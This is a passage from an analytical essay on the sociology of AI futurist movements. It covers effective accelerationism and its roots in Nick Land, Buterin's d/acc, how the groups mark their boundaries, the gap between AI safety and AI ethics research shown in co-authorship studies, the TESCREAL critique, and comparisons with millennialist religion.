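The *Notes* credit the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence to Nick Land, in what they call his "original founding text for accelerationism". Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and belonged to a group there called the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit. He described capitalism as an independent force that is remaking society for its own ends, and he expected humans to disintegrate as machines took over. Accelerationism in this older sense holds that the only way out of the problems of capitalism and technology is to intensify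 them. Some of its later followers were on the left and hoped the process would carry society beyond capitalism, while Land moved to the far right.

Land also used "hyperstition" for a belief that helps make itself true. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) quotes his remark that capitalist economies are extremely sensitive to hyperstition because confidence acts as a tonic. E/acc seems to put this into practice. If enough investors expect abundant AI, they will pay for the data centres it needs. Followers can use the same idea against the safety-focused camp by arguing that frightening stories about AI also help bring about what they describe.

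Land has expressed support for e/acc, but some of his readers reject it. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), from a blog on the older accelerationism, dismisses it as a "rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism". *The no-human future* (2026) holds that Land saw something much darker than his admirers in the technology industry do. Both have a point. Land did not promise that acceleration would be good for anyone, whereas Verdon and Andreessen present it as progress. Verdon adopted Land's picture of the market as a mind but left out most of the dread.

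### Andreessen's case for speed

Andreessen's manifesto depends much less on physics. It describes a "techno-capital machine" in which specialisation lowers prices and people spend the money they save on new things, because their wants are endless. Genetic Literacy Project quotes the accompanying definition of accelerationism, "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Gizmodo called the manifesto an apology for unrestrained capitalism.

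Its most quoted claim is that slowing AI down leads to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". This is More's proactionary principle in stronger language. "Murder" is the wrong word for a delay that aims to save people, but the harm from delay is real and can be roughly bounded.

About 60 million people die each year, out of about 8 billion. Suppose, very generously, that AI would prevent every one of those deaths, and that slowing down postpones this by a year. Counting only people now alive, the delay is still worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

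60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points.

Someone who thinks the danger is close to zero, as Verdon does, will not believe that any delay could reduce it enough to justify waiting. Someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent needs only to believe that a year of safety research would remove about a thirteenth of it. An accelerationist might still object that a pause would not be spent on research, or that it would hand control of AI to a government or a few firms, which would create another danger. Both sides care about the deaths. Their dispute is therefore mostly about the size of the risk and whether waiting reduces it.

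### Buterin's middle position

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with *My techno-optimism*, a 10,000-word essay (Fortune, 2023). He agreed that technology is wonderful and that delaying it does great harm, but argued that AI is different from other technologies and calls for unusual care. He proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. He wanted to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, ahead of those that help an attacker.

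Buterin objected to both camps for the same reason. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes him criticizing plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and trust it to use that power wisely. Examples would be a safety-minded regulator with authority over all large computers and a company that won the race to AGI. The physicist Michael Nielsen welcomed Buterin's essay and observed in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that it joins ideas often thought to be in tension.

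One difficulty is that many technologies are not clearly defensive. A program that finds flaws in software is equally useful for repairing it and for breaking into it. And if a superintelligence could overcome any defence, building the defences first would not be enough. Buterin seems to have taken these problems seriously. *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) restates the programme but also considers a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency, a much more drastic restriction than most accelerationists would tolerate.

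D/acc soon gained some organised support. A start-up programme in London and San Francisco adopted the idea, offering living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000. 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, advertised it to its podcast audience. Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) ended a one-day summit on the subject, with Buterin and Robin Hanson among the speakers.

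Verdon has said that e/acc is a framework anyone can "fork", a programmer's word for copying a project and taking it in a new direction. D/acc is a fork in that sense, not a schism, because Buterin did not lead a group of members out of e/acc, and people from either camp could adopt his idea without leaving it.

### A counter-movement with shared ancestors

E/acc does badly on the four tests for a schism. Its founders and the people they attacked had never belonged to a single body. Verdon's published biographies mention no time in a rationalist or EA organisation. The other founders' pseudonyms make their pasts harder to check, but nobody has described a group of effective altruists leaving together to join them. The founders built no rival to EA's charities, only a newsletter and a large presence on Twitter. On the last test, both sides claim to serve the future of civilisation, but e/acc,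 whose name makes fun of EA, has never claimed to be the true effective altruism.

Effective accelerationism looks much more like a counter-movement than a schism. The sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg set out the standard theory in *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996), drawing heavily on the American conflict over abortion. They expected a counter-movement to appear when the first movement shows signs of success, when its goals threaten some people's interests, and when those people can find political allies.

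These conditions explain e/acc's growth better than its origin. In May 2022 EA was rich and its ideas about AI were influential inside the laboratories, but there was no pause letter and little prospect of strict regulation. By the autumn of 2023 both existed, investors had money at stake, and the movement had a powerful ally in Andreessen. People sympathetic to e/acc also describe it as a reaction. In *Accelerate or Die!*, the investor Joe Lonsdale introduces an interview with Verdon by calling e/acc a "cultural counterforce", and Deep Tech Week's conference biography, *Beff Jezos*, uses the word "counter-movement".

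Torres sees a "family dispute" instead. On a map of ideologies five feet across, Torres would put e/acc an inch from the part of EA concerned with the far future, and the study of AI's present harms about three feet away. Both groups want to spread through space, use vastly more energy and keep consciousness going, and both talk about having the highest "impact". Verdon even named his company Extropic. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in November 2023, described himself as "basically e/acc" on everything except human-level AI.

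The shared vocabulary is weak evidence for a split. Meyer and Staggenborg also expected opposing movements to shape each other, and people parodying EA would borrow its words. The shared ancestry is better evidence of a connection. Giulio Prisco, who became an Extropian in the 1990s, wrote in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) that e/acc gave him feelings similar to those he had then, and that it covered everything the old Extropian list used to discuss. Yudkowsky came from the same list and reached the opposite conclusion about AI.

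But the Extropy Institute had been closed for sixteen years when e/acc began, and descent from a common ancestor is not a schism. The older transhumanist following did divide over e/acc. Prisco could find no reason to refuse the new label, while others from the same circles regarded e/acc as a threat to human survival. The Methodist and Baptist churches split in a similar way, when a movement and its counter-movement both had followers inside them, though the transhumanists had no comparable organization left to divide.

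E/acc also gives mixed evidence on whether belief or money drives these conflicts. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* argues that EA and e/acc both put a thin philosophical veneer on the industry's usual impulses. That fits the investors, who had reason to dislike regulation before they encountered Jeremy England's ideas. It partly fits Verdon, who founded an AI chip company the same year. It is a weaker explanation for the followers who owned no shares and mainly gained a sense of belonging to the optimists.

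### After the label

*The slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, says that the movement peaked in the summer of 2024 and is now mostly dead. According to the essay, it declined without being refuted, because believing in AI no longer set its followers apart once everyone agreed that AI mattered. Meanwhile, AI had become associated with lost jobs and a flood of mediocre products, which made optimism about it harder to sustain. A commenter suggests that e/acc faded because it won, having tied itself to Donald Trump's movement and got the lightly regulated industry it wanted.

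404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argues that accelerationists badly damaged their own cause by supporting Trump.

The people involved stayed in touch even as the label went out of fashion. In March 2026 Verdon and Buterin debated whether anyone can steer acceleration, on a podcast run by the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm, a16z. The programme notes to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* contrast pushing forward as fast as possible with going more carefully to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. a16z released the debate again in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Hsu interviewed Verdon for a documentary called *Machine God*, and in the July interview, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, Verdon was still defending the physics and arguing against a pause.

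Hostility to EA has spread well beyond the people who started e/acc. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) attributes much of the current campaign against AI safety to industry insiders and political groups. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) reports that on 16 September 2026 an account linked to the US Department of War posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and a caption promising that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country".

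## How the groups mark and police their boundaries

The caption with the promise that the United States would never be "an effective altruist country" used the name for a kind of person readers should not want to be, without explaining what effective altruists believe. Sociologists call this boundary maintenance, meaning the words, tests and practices a group uses to keep clear who belongs.

### Boundaries in talk and boundaries in practice

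In *Ethnic Groups and Boundaries* (1969), the Norwegian anthropologist Fredrik Barth argued that researchers should look less at the customs inside a group and more at the boundary around it. Customs change and people cross the boundary, but the group lasts as long as people keep sorting one another into insiders and outsiders. In Darfur, for example, Fur farmers who acquired enough cattle took up herding and came to count as Baggara, but the distinction between Fur and Baggara survived. Similarly, the Extropians remained a distinct group even though Max More kept rewriting their principles.

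*The Study of Boundaries in the Social Sciences* (Lamont and Molnár, 2002) distinguishes symbolic boundaries from social ones. Symbolic boundaries are the distinctions people make when they classify one another, and examples include taboos, attitudes and patterns of likes and dislikes (Lamont, Pendergrass and Pachucki, *Symbolic Boundaries*). Social boundaries show in who gets money and opportunities, and in who regularly marries, eats or works with whom. Lamont and Molnár treat a symbolic boundary as necessary but not sufficient for a social one, because a distinction constrains people's lives only once it is widely agreed. An insult on Twitter is therefore evidence of a symbolic boundary, but finding a social one requires records of jobs, grants or joint work.

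People also draw boundaries because they gain from them. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, used "boundary-work" to mean the way scientists make science compare well with something else when they describe it to the public. His main example is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who wanted more public money and respect for science and saw the clergy and engineers as rivals. Tyndall presented science as practical and tested by experiment when he compared it with religion, because the clergy claimed credit when prayers seemed to end a cattle plague or cure a prince of typhoid. He encouraged a trial, never carried out, that would compare one hospital's death rate before and after the nation prayed for it. He presented science as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he compared it with engineering, because engineers had built the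 railways with little help from scientists.

Tyndall could have sincerely believed both descriptions. Gieryn notes that sociologists had explained such talk either as a way to compete for power or money, or as a way to ease the strain of conflicting demands on the speaker. He follows the anthropologist Clifford Geertz in thinking that it can do both at once. This makes it harder to tell whether the futurist groups divide over identity or over money, since the same sentence may serve both.

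### Labels

In January 2024 the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman wrote in Prospect that OpenAI's board had included thinkers "known as 'doomers'", and that accelerationists opposed them. The phrase doesn't identify who calls them that. People mostly use "doomer" for others, and it suggests that a person's views come from a gloomy temperament, when that person might claim to have an argument. Accelerationists use "decel", short for "decelerationist", in a similar way. Its meaning has become so loose that during Donald Trump's second term 404 Media applied it to Trump himself, who has never belonged to the safety-focused camp.

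People choose other labels for themselves. By 2023 Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan had "e/acc" in their profiles, which took almost no effort and showed strangers which side they were on. Such a label is also easy to drop, which may be part of why the movement shrank so quickly once the label stopped being interesting.

Labels also group together people who disagree with each other. Zuckerman quotes the list of enemies in Andreessen's manifesto, which includes "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". Many people in these fields study discrimination or privacy and think talk of human extinction is a distraction. Andreessen treated them all as people who wanted to slow technology down.

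### Numbers and jargon

A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to an AI catastrophe. Dario Amodei put his at between 10 and 25 per cent in an October 2023 interview, and Guillaume Verdon's is close to zero. The question sounds precise, but people often answer different questions. Suppose two people both think there is a 60 per cent chance that somebody builds AGI this century, and a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe if so. One of them may report 25 per cent. The other may report

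0.60 × 0.25 = 15 per cent,

and they would appear to disagree although they believe exactly the same thing. They may also differ over whether "doom" means extinction or covers any permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

A person's p(doom) shows which of the two camps they belong to only at the extremes. It is probably better at separating both camps from everyone else. Verdon and Amodei give very different answers, but both accept that the question can be answered, while a researcher who studies biased hiring software may see no reason to have a p(doom) at all.

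Private vocabulary also marks insiders. Brennan explains in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024) that rationalists and effective altruists talk of "getting off the crazy train" when they refuse to follow an argument any further towards a repugnant conclusion. One person might accept that AI could kill everyone but not that a huge population of barely happy people is better than a small, very happy one. The phrase is useful because it lets people admit that they have stopped without a principle to justify where. People who use it also assume that everyone present started out following such arguments, and an outsider might not see why anyone would.

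The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, formally restricts membership to people who have won "significant trust" from existing members, usually by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong first. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the forum's moderators do not consider a job in alignment sufficient. An academic who has never posted on LessWrong has to join one community's conversation to take part in what is supposed to be a field, although the forum does need some way to keep out bad posts, and moderators who read the work arguably do better than a journal that goes by credentials.

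Safety researchers also describe their work as distinct from the rest of AI. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that ordinary AI research has to show that a system can do something, whereas safety research has to show that it will not do something, even when provoked. A system that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time would normally be excellent, but the remaining 0.1 per cent might include a catastrophic failure. Navaie concludes that safety research needs stricter standards of evidence than neighbouring fields.

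This is boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, and the argument may still be right, but the field's own record is awkward. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is very small and only one person coded it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers citing such checks runs from zero to 27.8 per cent, so the practice is unlikely to be common. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations.

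### Disavowal

Eliezer Yudkowsky disavowed the neoreactionary blog *More Right*, publicly denying that it was an offshoot of LessWrong. People also disavow groups that others think they belong to. In a *Wired* interview published in March 2025, Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic and Dario Amodei's sister, said that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it somewhat outdated.

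The remark surprised many effective altruists. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, had co-founded the movement's largest funder, now called Coefficient Giving, and he worked at Anthropic. She may have meant only that she didn't use the label. But the company had good reasons to want some distance from EA. FTX's collapse had damaged the movement's reputation, and officials hostile to regulation were using its influence as an argument against Anthropic. The disavowal moved a symbolic boundary but didn't change people's working relationships or friendships.

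In April 2026 Denise Dresser, OpenAI's new revenue chief, contrasted the company with Anthropic in a memo to staff. She wrote that Anthropic was building its message on "fear, restriction" and the belief that an elite few should control AI. She described OpenAI's own message as positive: build powerful systems with the right safeguards and give more people access. According to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft*, the memo also accused Anthropic of inflating its revenue figures and praised demand from business customers through Amazon.

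Dresser ran sales and was not recruiting for a movement, though an accelerationist could have written the sentence about fear. The two companies were selling similar products to the same businesses, and OpenAI was approaching an initial public offering. When products are hard to tell apart, a company benefits from saying that it stands for something different. Five months later Sam Altman publicly agreed with Dario Amodei that AI development should slow down, so the difference in principle was evidently not very stable.

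Gieryn's point about strain probably applies here too. OpenAI and Anthropic both build machines that their leaders have called potentially catastrophic. OpenAI's staff could take comfort in being the people who give everyone access, and Anthropic's staff in being the careful ones.

### The safety community as an object of study

The most detailed outside description of how the AI safety community keeps itself together is a 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, who worked on it at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. They examined how the community's social, intellectual and organisational habits develop and maintain it, and concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts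 as knowledge.

The study is qualitative. The researchers chose four places where the community produces its ideas and described what goes on in each:

- **Web forums and career advice**, through which newcomers find both the arguments and the jobs.
- **Forecasting**, in which people estimate when AGI will arrive and what it will do.
- **Safety research**, which often circulates outside the usual academic journals.
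- **Prize competitions**, in which funders pay for answers to questions they have chosen.

Researchers found that the community's activities reinforce one another. A student may join a reading group, learn the arguments on a forum, take a job at a laboratory and then write papers for the same forum. Members who move into companies, universities and policy organisations take the community's assumptions with them. The ideas have outlasted the collapse of FTX, one of the community's richest backers.

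Prizes for criticism are ambiguous evidence of a group's openness. In September 2022 FTX's charitable fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views on AI. Closed groups don't usually pay strangers to disagree with them, but the fund had picked the questions, and entrants had to argue in terms its staff would find persuasive.

Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately studied only one community, so their work cannot show that AI safety is more closed than AI ethics, string theory or any other small field. Most fields have favourite forums and funders. Because the study is descriptive, it also cannot show whether members agree because they absorbed the community's beliefs or because they already found the arguments convincing when they joined. Answering that would require following people from before they joined.

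Transformer's article suggests that social ties in AI safety are unusually dense, with researchers, funders and company staff often living together or dating in a few neighbourhoods of the Bay Area and London. It also reports that Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said he can just message a friend but has to vet a stranger from the internet. In this account, outsiders are overlooked because people who expect superintelligence within a few years feel they have no time to look for them, not because anyone is trying to exclude them. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the criticism comes from a source fairly close to the field.

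### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

The division between AI safety and AI ethics is easier to measure, because researchers on both sides publish signed papers. Safety research developed from Bostrom and Yudkowsky's concerns about machines that people cannot control. Ethics research grew out of studies of systems already in use, such as face recognition that made more mistakes on darker-skinned women. Ethics researchers say that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is harming now. Safety researchers sometimes reply that demands for justice are too vague for an engineer to act on.

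The exchange has often been sharp. In 2023, when an interviewer raised present dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, answered that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but it settles how to divide the money only if the risk of extinction is large and the money would reduce that risk.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (December 2025), Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how far apart AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, selected those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper by the share of its safety and ethics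 keywords that were about safety, so 1 is pure safety and 0 is pure ethics. They then scored authors based on their papers.

Roytburg and Miller's main analysis covers the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, and counts two authors as linked if they have written a paper together. They report that 83.1 per cent of links are between authors on the same side. The figure is 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers.

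It looks odd that the overall figure is higher than both of its parts, but the arithmetic works. For every 100 links between two safety researchers, those percentages imply about 36 links across the divide and 77 between two ethics researchers. A cross-link counts against both sides when each is measured separately but only once in the total, so the overall figure is

(100 + 77) ÷ (100 + 77 + 36) = 177 ÷ 213 ≈ 83 per cent.

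The other 17 per cent of links cross the divide. For comparison, these 213 links have 426 ends, of which safety researchers hold 236 and ethics researchers 190. If people had paired up at random, the share of cross-links would have been

2 × (236 ÷ 426) × (190 ÷ 426) ≈ 49 per cent.

So people worked across the divide about a third as often as random pairing would produce.

Some of this gap comes from the way the study labels people. An author's label depends on their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper. Someone who has written only pure safety papers cannot have written one with someone who has written only pure ethics papers, because the joint paper would have to be both. Every link between the two sides must therefore involve someone with a mixed record whom the study placed on one side. For an author with only two papers, one joint paper is half the evidence for their label.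 Roytburg and Miller checked their results against networks with randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling also removes the built-in similarity between co-authors, so this check cannot correct for that similarity. For each pair of co-authors, a fairer test would label both people using only the papers they did not write together.

The study also found that 51 per cent of the repeat authors had mixed records, which is hard to reconcile with two completely separate camps. But a few stray keywords are enough for an author to be classed as mixed, so this figure probably exaggerates how many people really do both.

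Roytburg and Miller stress that a few people connect the two sides. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The figure was still 86.4 per cent when the safety and ethics labels were randomly shuffled, so nearly all of the concentration comes from the network as a whole, in which a few prolific people connect everybody, and little of it from the divide between safety and ethics. Their measure of distance is more informative. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, about a fifth fewer than the 21.5 per cent under shuffled labels, so the two sides are further apart than chance would put them.

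The sample leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much safety research appears. Researchers who never submit to conferences are probably the least likely to work with ethicists, so including them might well have widened the gap.

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by main subject. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 (roughly 35 papers) to 6.4 per cent in 2025 (roughly 1,300), and overtook ethics papers. Eleven per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it a central subject.

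Here too, the result depends partly on the definitions. The model had to put each paper in one class, and the instructions defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would therefore count as ethics even if a laboratory's safety team had written it. The 254 papers that focus on race give Silva a better test, because they could have used either side's vocabulary. Only three described racial harm as a safety problem. More than half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5 per cent of all the papers, so an engineer who attends only the large technical conferences would rarely come across them.

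Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that the boundary is social as well as symbolic. The two fields have separate origins and were never one organisation, so Roytburg and Miller's term "schism" is wrong by the usual tests. Neither study identifies the cause of the separation. People who disagree about which harms matter would write separate papers, but so would people who agreed about everything and had separate funders, conferences and university departments.

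### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres drew a boundary around other people. Gebru had lost her job at Google after co-writing a paper on the dangers of large language models, and Torres had been a longtermist philosopher before turning against the idea. They introduced the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and published the full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises it section by section. It has four main premises:

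1. **Shared people.** The seven movements have many members in common, and Gebru and Torres place Sam Altman and Elon Musk in several. The same circle of billionaires, including Peter Thiel, Dustin Moskovitz and Marc Andreessen, has put tens of billions of dollars into them.
2. **Shared ideas.** The movements all promise a technological paradise and warn of an apocalypse, and AGI is supposed to bring one or the other.
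3. **Eugenic ancestry.** The movements descend from transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed. Early eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. From the 1990s, genetic engineering seemed to offer the same improvement within one generation.
4. **Present harm.** The attempt to build AGI is hurting people now. Nobody can properly test a system that is meant to do everything. Such systems also consume enormous resources, and companies that talk about saving humanity avoid answering for what their products do.

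They conclude that engineers should stop trying to build AGI and build systems with defined tasks instead.

The most obvious objection to the premise about ancestry is that an idea's origins do not show whether it is true or harmful. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistics of correlation. Researchers who measure racial bias in software routinely use correlations, and nobody thinks this makes them eugenicists. Gebru and Torres reply that the old attitudes are still present, citing leading figures' offensive statements, support for Charles Murray's work on race and intelligence, and a general preoccupation with IQ. Their argument is then about what people now believe rather than ancestry, which is the right kind of claim to make. But quotations from leaders are poor evidence of what the thousands of people who joined a movement to buy malaria nets believe.

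Other critics object that the bundle combines people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky would use military force to stop people from building AGI, and Andreessen thinks that slowing it down amounts to murder. Torres answers that e/acc and EA imagine more or less identical futures. This reply appears in material collected on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded.

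Brennan grants much of this. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would notice that both sides believed in voting and free speech, and would need a name for what they had in common. Brennan thinks "TESCREAL" can similarly give a confused outsider a name for what Yudkowsky and Andreessen share.

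Whether it is fair to lump the groups together therefore depends on the question. The acronym can help someone understand what Silicon Valley hopes for in a thousand years, but it won't help a legislator decide whether to restrict AI next year. It confuses that second question because Torres, according to Brennan, supports a moratorium on AI research that might be permanent, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's position than either is to Andreessen's.

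Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a conversation as the beliefs of everyone taking part in it. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle space. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that he was apparently great friends with cosmists but had never met one. Brennan also thinks Torres mistakes moral philosophers' thought experiments for plans. Philosophers do discuss whether a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh many certain deaths, but they mostly treat the conclusion that it could as a paradox to escape. People who work on AI risk generally think the danger is large and will come this century, which would make their dispute with Torres mostly about facts. Anyone who thought AI might kill everyone within thirty years would worry about it, whether or not they cared about people born a million years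 from now.

This seems right about most of the people concerned, but a little too reassuring. Some longtermists have argued that the number of possible future people makes tiny risks overwhelmingly important, and donors have read these arguments. Brennan's argument is weaker when it attacks Torres's own vision, because Torres's criticism of others could be right even if that vision is terrible. The vision includes an end to economic growth and would, Brennan says, lead to the deaths of premature babies who depend on machines.

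Brennan deals mostly with Torres and hardly addresses the premise about present harm, which is the strongest of the four and does not depend on the others. Someone who had never heard of Galton or the Extropians could still doubt that a general-purpose system can be tested. Navaie, writing as a safety researcher, agrees that no finite set of tests can establish that such a system is safe. He wants better records and more outside checking, while Gebru and Torres want companies to stop building these systems. They could usefully debate this without deciding who counts as a eugenicist.

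For a while, Andreessen's Twitter profile described him as a "TESCREAList", as Torres (2023) noted in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Targets sometimes adopt a hostile name and keep it, as the Methodists did, but the Methodists already had meetings and a leader. Lamont and Molnár describe work by the sociologist Richard Jenkins, who argued that a collective identity needs both people who feel they belong together and outsiders who recognise them as a group. Outsiders recognise TESCREAL as a group, but hardly anybody apart from Andreessen has claimed to belong to it, and he presumably did so for fun.

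### Small differences

Sigmund Freud used the phrase "the narcissism of small differences" for the feuding and mutual ridicule between similar neighbouring peoples, such as the Spanish and the Portuguese or the English and the Scots. The phrase could also describe two groups that read science fiction and expect superintelligence, yet accuse each other of endangering humanity. Freud wrote in *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930) that the name "does not do much to explain" such hostility.

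He did suggest that members of a group get on better with each other when they have outsiders to be hostile to. This fits e/acc fairly well. Its followers were split between left and right and disagreed about whether humans should survive, so making fun of effective altruists may have been a large part of what they had in common. However, this mechanism does not explain why the outsiders should be similar to the group, since hostility to very different outsiders would work just as well.

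Similarity also predicts hostility poorly among the futurists. Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog and most of their assumptions, and remained on good terms through a long disagreement. Max More and Yudkowsky can still debate politely after thirty years. Safety and ethics researchers differ in training, methods and politics, and have been much ruder to each other. It is also unclear who gets to decide that a difference is small. Brennan's peasant might consider these differences small, but the people involved disagree about whether a machine is about to kill their children.

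Competition for the same things explains more of these cases. OpenAI and Anthropic want the same customers, and safety and ethics researchers want the same grants and the attention of the same officials. Hanson had a professor's salary and wasn't competing with Yudkowsky for anything. Similar groups often compete, which would produce the pattern Freud described without any narcissism. Most of the anonymous e/acc followers who insulted "decels" on Twitter had nothing to sell, so the explanation fits them least well.

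## Apocalyptic belief and the comparison with religion

Many people in these movements believe that the fate of the world depends on AI. This belief, rather than competition, helps explain why even those with nothing to sell argue about AI so intensely. It is also one reason scholars and journalists so often compare the movements with religions.

Apocalyptic belief is the expectation that the present world will soon end. It can be hopeful. Early Christians expected God to overthrow their oppressors and raise the righteous in new bodies to live in a perfect world. Scholars call the hope for such a world millennialism, after the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, and now apply the term to some secular movements too.

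### Types of millennialism

The historian Norman Cohn, who studied medieval revolutionaries, defined millennialism as belief in a salvation that would be collective, earthly, imminent, total and the work of supernatural powers. Catherine Wessinger (2024), in *Why Study Millennialism Today?*, finds this definition too narrow to cover movements around the world. She defines millennialists as people who expect an imminent change, after which the faithful will live well together, in heaven or on earth, free from the unpleasant limits of human life. A divine or superhuman agent brings about the change, either alone or with the help of people who follow its plan.

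Wessinger distinguishes two main types of millennialism. Catastrophic millennialists think humanity is in decline and expect a superhuman power to destroy the present world before creating the new one. Progressive millennialists think humanity is improving and can build the new world by following a superhuman plan. She worked out the progressive type from the life of Annie Besant, a British reformer who led the Theosophical Society from India. Besant did educational and political work there because she believed hidden Masters were guiding humanity towards a "New Civilization", and she announced that a World Teacher was about to appear.

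Progressive millennialism can also be deadly. Wessinger counts Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which about thirty million people starved to death, as an example.

### How well the two camps fit

Accelerationists look like progressive millennialists. Verdon and his co-author tell followers to side with the "will of the universe", which takes the place of a superhuman plan, and Andreessen promises abundance for everyone. But millennialists expect people to be saved, whereas Verdon would be content for machines to replace people, so his followers cannot count on being there to enjoy the result. He also describes civilisations that use more and more energy rather than a final, perfect state.

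Catastrophic millennialists welcome the catastrophe they predict because they believe it will sweep away evil and the faithful will survive. The safety-focused camp also warns of catastrophe, but Yudkowsky expects a badly built superintelligence to kill everyone, including the people who warned about it, and he expects nothing better to follow. He is also trying to prevent it, whereas people who long for Judgement Day don't usually try to stop it.

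Wessinger has a better category for this camp, "avertive apocalypticism", in which believers think they can prevent the coming disaster. The folklorist Daniel Wojcik adds "avertive millennialism", in which salvation follows if they succeed. The second term describes people such as Amodei, who fears a catastrophe but expects AI to cure most major diseases if all goes well.

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec comes closest to the catastrophic type. He predicted that robots would supersede humanity and that some people would join them by copying their minds into machines. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, James Hughes (2012) quotes Moravec's warning that anyone who fails to keep up is "likely to be eaten", and compares this fate to damnation.

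| Type | What believers expect | Closest futurist example |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic millennialism | A superhuman power destroys the old world and saves the faithful | Moravec |
| Progressive millennialism | People build the new world by following a superhuman plan | Verdon, Andreessen |
| Avertive apocalypticism | Believers can prevent the disaster | Yudkowsky today |
| Avertive millennialism | Believers prevent the disaster, and salvation follows | Amodei |

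The avertive types fit partly because they are so broad. Wessinger's examples include a Catholic group that prays the rosary to hold off the apocalypse, but engineers who track asteroids also believe they can prevent a disaster. The two differ in whether their method could work, which a classification of beliefs does not settle. The safety-focused camp also lacks the superhuman plan. Its members hope for nearly the reverse, that a superhuman machine will follow a human plan.

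The young Yudkowsky may be the best match, since he wanted to reach the singularity quickly and trusted a superintelligence to work out the rest. He later moved from something like progressive millennialism to avertive millennialism. Wessinger stresses that millennialists often change type as circumstances change. Yudkowsky's supporters did not split when he changed his view, so even a complete reversal of what people expect from the apocalypse is not enough to cause a schism.

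### The singularity as a religious hope

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science books about robots. His main texts are two books by Moravec and two by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (Geraci 2010, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*). Both writers regard the body as a hindrance to the mind. In their books, evolution takes God's place and will soon rescue people by letting them upload their minds into machines. They also expect future minds to resurrect the dead by simulating them so accurately that the copies are as good as the originals.

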